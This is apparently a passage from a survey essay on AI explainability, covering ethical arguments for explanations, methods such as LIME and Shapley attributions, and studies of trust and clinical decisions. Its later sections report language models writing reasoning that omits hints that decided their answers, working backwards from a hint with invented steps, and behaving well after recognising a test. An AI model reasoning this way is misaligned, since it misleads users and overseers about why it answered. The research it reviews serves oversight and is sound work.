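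Robbins argues that post hoc explanations have no ethical value, whether or not users can verify a system's output. When users can verify it, they don't need to know how the system reached it. Once a biopsy has shown whether a mole is cancerous, nobody needs to know that the mole had a particular kind of edge. When users can't verify the output, they have to judge the considerations behind it, but Robbins thinks that a post hoc explanation is no guide to these. It is like an English translation from a language that only the translator can read. A system that rejects a loan application might rely on a combination of features that stands in for race, and an explanation wouldn't reveal this to a bank officer who didn't recognise the combination. Robbins allows that explanations can be useful to researchers, who might learn of an unexpected sign of skin cancer and then test it.

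The mole example supports Robbins less than it seems to. Doctors biopsy a lesion that the system labels cancerous, but a patient whose lesion is labelled benign usually goes home, and a missed cancer goes unnoticed until it has spread. Doing a biopsy after every benign label would catch these mistakes but leave the classifier hardly worth having. The doctor therefore needs a way to choose which benign labels to check, and an overlay that highlights the wrong part of the arm might help her choose. The useful question is whether it is practical to check an output in time.

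The comparison with translation also goes too far. Someone who cannot read the original can still test a translation by acting on it, and Peters's masking test is similar. If an explanation cites the mole's border as decisive, developers can blur the border and see whether the system's output changes. But this won't uncover every stand-in for race. Comparing the system's decisions for different groups, as Krishnan recommends, is a better way to look for them.

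Many outputs of general-purpose models mix the two kinds. A pharmacist can check the doses in a chatbot's treatment plan against a reference book, but deciding whether the plan is best for a frail patient who would rather stay at home takes judgement.

### More accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that people who care only about results needn't conclude, as they often do, that a hospital should use the most accurate system it can get. This is because in high-stakes work a person usually makes the final decision using the system's output, and what matters is how good those decisions are.

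A doctor can make worse decisions with a more accurate classifier. Suppose one classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 lesions. It is wrong so rarely that the doctor stops paying much attention. She accepts 882 of its correct classifications but catches only 5 of its 100 mistakes, so 887 of her final decisions are correct. A second classifier is right about only 800 of the lesions, and its more frequent mistakes keep her alert. She accepts 760 of its correct classifications and catches 140 of its 200 mistakes, so 900 of her final decisions are correct. Similarly, in an experiment that Buijsman cites, recruiters with a more accurate system chose worse than recruiters with a less accurate one. People can also lose the benefit of a good system by ignoring it.

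Buijsman thinks good explanations would help with both problems, because people would spot mistakes sooner and accept correct verdicts more easily. Explanations also matter after the decision. A person who wants to contest a decision may agree with all the facts but dispute the reasoning, which she can't do if nobody can tell her what it was. An organisation that wants to prevent a mistake from recurring also has to find out why it happened. Sometimes the pattern of errors is enough to suggest the cause, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Many errors are less obvious, and Buijsman admits that even a good explanation may not lead to a precise repair, since developers can often do little except retrain the model.

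Existing explanations barely improve people's decisions in most of the studies Buijsman reviews, which is a difficulty for this argument. Buijsman answers that these explanations also fail to improve people's ability to predict what the system will do, so they haven't produced understanding, and the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves an argument for explanations that developers mostly can't supply yet, while a hospital has to decide what to do now.

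Buijsman therefore proposes requiring instead that people be able to explain the final decision, whether or not anyone can explain the model. Organisations can meet this requirement by giving AI a role other than proposing the decision. In one of Buijsman's examples, a system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. Doctors then base the diagnosis on test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined each patient's images separately, and a patient had further tests if either found something suspicious. In a third example, an insurer's system automatically pays the claims it scores highly. An employee considers the rest without its help, so someone can always explain a rejection.

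The proposal works around the lack of good explanations and would suit the lesion classifier. The hospital could use the classifier to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first, and leave the diagnosis to the dermatologist and the biopsy. But the opaque part of such a process can still affect people. If the insurer's system sends more claims from one neighbourhood to manual review, those customers wait longer for their money and nobody can tell them why. Similarly, a patient could wait two months because the classifier put him at the bottom of the list, without anyone being able to tell him why it did. Moving AI to an earlier stage reduces the need to explain it only if little depends on that stage.

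Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, all things considered, there is no reason based on outcomes to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain. Any remaining objection would have to be based on what institutions owe people.

### What institutions owe to the people affected

Baron mentions one such case on The Philosopher's Zone. A government agency tells a woman that she owes it a large sum, and when she asks why, the agency can say only that an AI system calculated the amount. The figure may be correct, and the agency may have excellent grounds for believing it, but she still has too little information to challenge it.

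Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*. People use this ability to plan around the rules to get what they want, and to challenge mistakes or unfair decisions afterwards. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to leave, such as a tax office. The right is to explanations of the rules behind decisions, covering both what caused a decision and what is supposed to justify it. Vredenburgh argues that institutions can provide these explanations without too great a burden. The philosopher Bram Vaassen makes a related argument from autonomy. People shape their lives by working out what will follow from their choices, and someone who doesn't know why a bank refused her a loan can't tell whether to pay off a debt, change jobs or give up.

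In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) regards explanation as a duty owed first to the political community. Officials and companies that use AI to set and enforce rules are governing people, and this power is legitimate only if the community can see that they are using it properly. The duty requires that the powerful be able to account for their decisions in general, more than that they explain every decision to every person. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), such an account includes showing that the training data were appropriate as evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

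These arguments don't depend on explanations making decisions more accurate, so they apply even to a system whose results nobody could improve. That makes them hard to refute with test scores, but it also means an institution can't satisfy them with just any explanation. *Justifiability and AI* uses a philosophical distinction between *motivating* reasons, which moved someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. A list of the features that lowered a loan applicant's score is at best like a set of motivating reasons. To contest the refusal, she also needs to know why the bank thinks those features are a fair basis for lending.

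Institutions can meet part of the duty without explaining how the model works internally. They can publish what a system is for, what its developers trained it to maximise, how well it performs and for whom, and how people can appeal. Buijsman thinks this gives people a good basis for opposing a whole system but not for disputing a single decision, which can be wrong even when the system is acceptable.

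There is no agreement that people have a general right to an explanation. European law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to explanation (*Explanation and the right to explanation*). Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a weaker requirement, a duty to make algorithms understandable unless a more important consideration overrides it. Accuracy might override it in medical diagnosis, for example, and speed in an emergency.

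### Belief, permission and duty

A person could accept most of these arguments at once, because they answer different questions.

| Question | What the arguments support | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: may a doctor accept a verdict that nobody can explain? | Yes, if the system has a good record on cases like this one | Whether opacity rules out trust anyway, as Fan holds, and whether science needs more, as Koskinen and Peters hold in different degrees |
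| Permission: may a hospital use the system? | Yes, if its staff make good decisions with it and can correct mistakes | Whether the explanations now available improve those decisions |
| Duty: what must an institution tell the people it affects? | Enough to contest a serious decision, especially if they cannot go elsewhere | Whether this is a general right, and whether a post hoc explanation can satisfy it |

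Baron's argument is about belief and trust, so it doesn't excuse a bank from explaining itself to an applicant. Vredenburgh's argument also doesn't give the bank's staff a reason to doubt an accurate credit score. Buijsman limits the 2026 argument to what is permissible and does not claim that a justified belief requires an explanation. Ferrario and Loi's account covers both the doctor's belief about the classifier and the patient's belief about the doctor who uses it. Explanations may matter to the patient's belief even if they add nothing to the doctor's.

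The answers still affect one another. A hospital with no good reason to believe that a classifier is reliable shouldn't use it on patients. A bank that owes its customers reasons shouldn't let a system decide if it can't get those reasons from the system. The doctor may rely on the assessor's test in believing the label for the patient's dark patch, but she should also be able to tell him why she is sending him home. The label alone isn't much of a reason, even with the 93% figure. She could say that the border is regular, that the patch hasn't changed in two years and that the classifier agrees with her. If the label is all she has, she could offer him a biopsy.

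## What do interpretability methods and models' own explanations tell a user?

A doctor might hope to get reasons to give a patient from the classifier, and a bank might hope for the same from its scoring model. Developers have several methods that produce something like a reason, but each provides different information about the model, and users can easily mistake one kind for another.

### Simple models and local surrogates

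Suppose a bank gives an applicant 40 points for a good income, 25 for five years in the same job and 15 for never missing a payment, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. A woman with a good income and no missed payments, but a new job, gets 55. She can redo the sum and see exactly why the bank refused her, but she doesn't learn whether five years in the same job deserves 25 points.

If the bank uses a neural network instead, it can explain the refusal with a *local surrogate* such as LIME, the method from the flu example. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the network on all of them, and fits a points system to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The points may be badly wrong for applicants unlike her, and they depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Afroogh and colleagues add that such explanations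 tend to be less accurate near the boundary between approval and refusal. Most doubtful cases lie there, so the method is weakest for the applicants who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

### A Shapley example

Another common method divides a model's score among the features that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way for partners to share what they had earned together. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much the score changes with each addition. A feature's attribution is the average change from adding it, taken over all the orders.

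The table shows how two hypothetical models score loan applicants.

| What the applicant has | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a good income nor a long job | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A good income only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| A long job only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first model, if an applicant has both features, her income raises the score by 0.3 when added first (from 0.2 to 0.5) and by 0.6 when added after the job (from 0.3 to 0.9). Its attribution is the average, 0.45. The job raises the score by 0.1 when added first and by 0.4 when added after income, so its attribution is 0.25. The two attributions add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

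In the second model, income adds 0.45 and the job adds 0.25, whichever is added first, so the attributions and the explanation the applicant receives are the same as in the first model. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 and she is thinking of changing employers before she applies. Without the long job, she would score 0.5 under the first model and fail, but 0.65 under the second and pass. She can't tell from the explanation whether changing employers would make her fail.

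The arithmetic is correct. Shapley attributions divide a score among the features, but averaging over the orders in which features are added removes the information about whether two features work separately or only together. She could have learned this from the four scores in the table. But a model with 20 such features has more than a million combinations, so nobody could read the full list, and practical tools have to estimate the averages. The tools also need a stand-in for a missing feature, such as the income of a typical applicant, and changing the stand-in changes the attributions.

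Attributions can still answer some questions well. Durán and Pozzi describe a related method, by Datta, Sen and Zick, that measures how much each input influences an output. Their example is Mr X, a 23-year-old from Vietnam whom a model classified as having a low income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. Mr X might suspect that his origins were the reason, but a bar chart showed that the main influences were his marital status, relationships and education. This is useful to know, but it doesn't rule out discrimination through stand-ins for ethnicity. Afroogh and colleagues mention the opposite error, in which an explanation makes a model seem to depend on race when it actually depends on something correlated with race, such as age.

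### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Under the first loan model, an applicant with only a good income could learn that she would have been approved if she had also been in her job for a long time. This tells her what she could change, but a model with dozens of features usually has many combinations of changes that would reverse a refusal, and the bank chooses which one to mention. The change also would not necessarily make her more likely to repay the loan.

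Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by making the change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates it this way. In one case, they gave Gemma-3-27B a short program containing a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggests that they set the range, but they play a different part in the calculation. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

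That is good evidence that the names misled the model, and gathering it required no knowledge of what happens inside the model. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

### The parts of a network

Karvonen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how the names led to the mistake. Researchers investigate such questions by recording how strongly a network's neurons respond to an input, then using a second program, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the pattern of responses into simpler components that people can label. They can then trace which components affect which others, or alter one and see whether the output changes.

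*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some components worked like a rough lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", while others did more exact arithmetic. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. A user would have found that explanation convincing, although it left out the lookup table.

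### Convincing and misleading explanations

In *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its *plausibility*, the degree to which it convinces people. They also distinguish between the evidence a method extracts from a model and the meaning a person reads into it. A network may tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills, or by the grassland and water around them. If an overlay highlights most of a photograph, a user who expects the model to rely on the animal will probably read the overlay as showing that it does.

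An explanation can mislead a user even when it accurately shows what the model used. Afroogh and colleagues report that explanation methods often highlight features that have no statistical connection with the outcome but that the model needs to perform well. For example, the brightness of the bare skin in the corner of a photograph may be unrelated to whether a mole is malignant, but the classifier may still use it to correct for the lighting when estimating how dark the mole is. An overlay that highlights the corner is then faithful, and the classifier is working properly, yet a doctor could reasonably conclude that the classifier was relying on the wrong part of the image. In Ferrario and Loi's example, a dermatologist overruled a classifier because the important pixels lay far from the lesion. The overlay alone couldn't show whether he was right to do so.

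Other explanations fail because the evidence is poor. Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* cites Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who showed that many popular methods for ranking features do no better than random attribution, although methods designed for a specific task can be reliable. Users can't tell from looking at an overlay whether the method that produced it is reliable.

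### Who explains the explainer?

Users therefore need some reason to believe an explanation. Durán and Pozzi argue that this leads to a regress. The program that explains a bank's model may be biased, miss something important or favour the bank. To rule this out, someone could use another program to explain the first, but that program would need checking as well. The chain could end with an explainer simple enough for people to examine completely, but by then it would be long, and someone would have to show that each link supports the one before. People could instead accept one of the explainers without checking it, but then their belief in the model would rest on something they had no grounds to believe.

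The regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only an explanation can justify belief in a program's output, but less so for anyone who accepts tests like Peters's masking of highlighted features, because the chain then ends in an experiment instead of another explainer. Durán's own computational reliabilism seems to allow this, since an explainer with a good record is a reliable process like any other. But an explanation then no longer lets the user see for herself why the model did something. She has to rely on the explainer's record, which may be poor for cases like hers.

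### Can an explanation be both accurate and readable?

Afroogh and colleagues believe that explanations of opaque models face a deeper difficulty, which they call a paradox. An explanation that accurately described how a network works would be far too complicated for most users. One simple enough for them to follow would have to omit or invent so much that it no longer described the network.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Oh presents her case, an explanation of an opaque model is only an approximation, often covers just a small part of what the model does, and may reveal reasoning that nobody could justify. Neither of the first two problems arises with the bank's points system, because the explanation the applicant reads is the model itself. Rudin's position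 is compatible with that of Afroogh and colleagues, who exempt interpretable models from the paradox.

How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the task. A loan application contains perhaps a few dozen entries that already mean something to people, so a short formula may work almost as well as a neural network. A photograph used to detect cancer contains millions of pixels that mean nothing on their own, and a formula short enough for a person to follow may miss more cancers than a network would. Alex John London's warning about preferring simple models therefore applies much more to cancer detection than to loan applications.

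Oh defends post hoc methods themselves. Scientists often learn from models they know to be simplified, and Oh thinks an explanation can likewise be true within limits that its users know and have tested, a condition called "bounded factivity". The explanation can be useful without describing the model perfectly, because researchers can treat what it suggests as a hypothesis and test it on other evidence, as in Robbins's example of an unexpected sign of skin cancer.

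The defence is narrower than its title suggests. Oh considers only models that help scientists make discoveries, assumes that researchers have free access to them, and excludes generative models and any method that does no better than chance. Researchers can also spend a year testing a hypothesis, which a doctor can't do while seeing a patient.

Still, Oh's idea shows a limit of the paradox. "If you crop the ruler out of this photograph, the label changes to malignant" is short, easy to understand and, if someone has tried it, accurate. It is far from a full account of the classifier, but the doctor didn't need one. The paradox rules out conveying everything a network does in a form that users can read, but a small true statement can still help a user who knows what it leaves out. The loan applicant didn't know what her explanation left out, which was the information she needed.

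### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many write out a series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and this often improves the answer. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and many researchers treat them as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, had central claims that depended on treating the steps as such a record.

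In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the wrong answer.

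Later studies turned this into a standard test. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time.

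In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for a hint from a stolen answer key to 53.9% for a claim that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

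These rates are higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more open. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. For the hint about the professor, a second method that first searched for key phrases gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model can mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion determined its answer.

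Omissions are much more common in the final answer, which is all that most users read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, searching the reasoning and the final answer for references to the hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did. Young found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. These omissions aren't necessarily concealment, since a final answer is normally a short summary. But they mean that a user who doesn't open the reasoning can't tell that a hint changed the answer.

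### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being false. A network does a huge number of calculations at once, so any account in sentences has to leave most of them out, but it may still describe part of what happened. They replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so the written steps had contributed to those answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

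The researchers also had models answer the same question many times. Given the hint about a professor, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this to mean that much of the failure to mention hints comes from selective reporting. But the other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden labels or marks on the page.

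The distinction is fair, and it matters to researchers who want to know whether written reasoning has any connection with the answer, but it helps users less. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug usually reads one reply, and doesn't benefit if another of 16 replies would have mentioned what influenced the answer. Which factors an explanation omits also matters more than how many. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful account can be selective, but require it to include every factor that was critical to the answer. They regard reasoning that leaves out a shortcut as incomplete but still usable after validation. When a hint decided the answer and the reasoning gives other grounds for it, they call the reasoning "actively misleading".

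Planted hints are also unusual. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly said no. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

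Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models are biased towards yes or no from the start and then produce arguments to fit, though they acknowledge that a differently worded question might lead a model to use different facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test and badly on the hint test, so neither result is a general measure of how far to believe what a model writes about itself.

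### Predicting a model from its explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from what a good explanation should let people do. If a model says that a patient's age made it suspect heart disease, a reader should be better at predicting its answer for a similar but younger patient. They gave five other language models the job of predicting, with and without the explanation, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

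gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 76% with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 20%. For the 18 models in the study, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations contained useful information but left out most of what the predictors needed to be right every time.

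Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation would have led any reader to expect it to continue straight.

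Models can also give counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would alter their answer. Researchers can check these by making the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the named change altered the answer more often in larger models, by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the commercial models they tested, so size may stop helping once a model is reasonably capable.

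It is unclear whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, and concluded that models have some privileged access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. The outside model did as well as the model predicting itself, so they found no sign of privileged access. The two studies used different models and tasks, and both results could be correct. Either way, a user has more reason to believe a model's account of itself when someone has tested that account against the model's behaviour.

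### What developers and auditors gain from access

Examining a model's internal components can reveal that its explanation of its reasoning is false, even when the explanation is convincing. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal components and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to reach that answer.

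Such tools have also done well in exercises where one team trains a model to have a secret habit or aim and another team tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools of this kind also help with behaviour that nobody has deliberately trained into a model. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But one tool produces descriptions of a network's activity in sentences, and these included a statement that the relevant part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

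Karvonen and colleagues think planted habits are easier to find than ordinary mistakes because they show up as something foreign to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for example, the word may be active inside the network even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something already in the prompt, such as a misleading name.

Internal access can still be useful despite this result. The agent could only read the network's activity, whereas developers can also change it and observe the effect. Developers most need such tools when they can't run a simple experiment, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test, even if its written output didn't mention this. Anthropic has used them for this, with caveats about how far to trust the results. The failure on easier questions with known answers is a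 reason to keep those caveats.

The tools can also suggest where to look for the cause of a fault. In one published case, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt, and a tool pointed to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. Developers can search the data for such pairs and remove them, but users can't. The tools' advantage may be smaller than it seems, because Karvonen and colleagues found that a language model could guess the cause in all four published cases of this kind from a description of the behaviour.

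For many questions, being able to experiment freely on a model may help an auditor more than being able to see inside it. She could take 500 photographs that contain a ruler, crop the ruler out of each one, and count how many of the lesion classifier's labels change. The doctor could use that count without seeing an overlay.

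## What do explanations do to people's trust and decisions?

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it comes with explanations. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they give later. If every study had compared two groups of equal size, one with explanations and one without, a correlation of this size would mean that a random person with explanations trusted the system more than a random person without them about 61% of the time. That figure would be 50% if explanations made no difference.

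The studies also disagree, and by the usual measure about 78% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. From the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so a developer who adds explanations to a product can't count on any increase in trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) found similar disagreement in ten studies of clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. Some of these studies had only 10 or 13 physicians.

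### More trust, deserved or not

A correlation between explainability and trust doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Sixty of the 90 studies used questionnaires, which record people's attitudes. Suppose coloured overlays raised doctors' trust in two lesion classifiers by one point out of seven, and one classifier was right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Explainability would correlate with trust in both cases, but doctors shouldn't have trusted the less accurate classifier any more than before. Only a study that also varies the system's quality can show whether explanations make trust more warranted.

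An explanation may raise trust even if it has no content. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebo explanations, which had the form of a reason but contained no information. The placebo group reported about as much trust as the group with real explanations. The study was small and could easily have missed a difference between these two groups, but it is a good reason not to treat a rise in trust as evidence that an explanation has informed anyone.

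Trust can also depend on who provides the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital platform that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had built it, rather than a profit-seeking company.

Measuring accuracy instead of attitudes can't show whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice if that advice is always correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested explanations only with correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice will improve their accuracy, including a placebo explanation.

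### Answers from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults, recruited online, difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included links to sources, in every combination. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answers but did not describe how the model had reached them.

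The experiment measured reliance as the share of cases in which people gave the same answer as Theta. It also measured accuracy and several attitudes.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Likely to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
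| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When answers came without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. When Theta was wrong, an explanation also made people more confident in their final answer, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People also asked fewer follow-up questions, which may be more worrying because asking another question is one of the few ways an ordinary user can discover a mistake.

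Sources raised people's agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. The links seem to have worked partly as a sign of quality, since 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers that came without sources. Others read the sources, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with one.

Whether explanations or sources improve accuracy more depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people answered 44.5% of questions correctly with neither, 47.7% with only explanations and 52.6% with only sources. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with explanations (72.1%) than with sources (69.2%). As in the example of the hundred lesions, explanations would do better only because people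 who see them agree more often with the model, which is usually right.

Some explanations did help people catch mistakes. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If newer models write more consistent explanations for their wrong answers, users will lose even this sign of a mistake.

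*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested the effect of adding explanations to AI advice based on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the overall gain must have come from people following right advice more often.

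People may treat an AI's explanation as part of its advice, and turn to other evidence when they want to check that advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more often in their decisions (a correlation of 0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the AI less. The correlations are small and don't show which came first, but they suggest that developers shouldn't take frequent use of explanations as a sign of careful checking.

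Making people more doubtful of AI advice doesn't necessarily help them judge when to rely on it. The 2026 review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which three interventions reduced acceptance of wrong advice in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Doctors with accurate and biased advice

Doctors know much more about their work than crowd workers know about trivia, so they might make better use of explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive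 pulmonary disease.

Clinicians in one experiment assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions that the researchers had made systematically biased. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%.

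| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (2.9 points above baseline) | 77.4% (4.4 above) |
| Biased | 61.7% (11.3 points below baseline) | 63.9% (9.1 below) |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy much more than explanations improved it. Without explanations, clinicians were about 14 points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may still have helped, since the interval includes a gain of 7 points, which would undo about half of the loss. But even with explanations, clinicians were clearly less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

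Heatmaps were also badly suited to exposing this kind of fault. A heatmap can show which part of an X-ray affected a prediction, but a clinician would have to work out that the model was responding to the patient's age.

The results for unbiased systems are also modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant, and it may have come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order.

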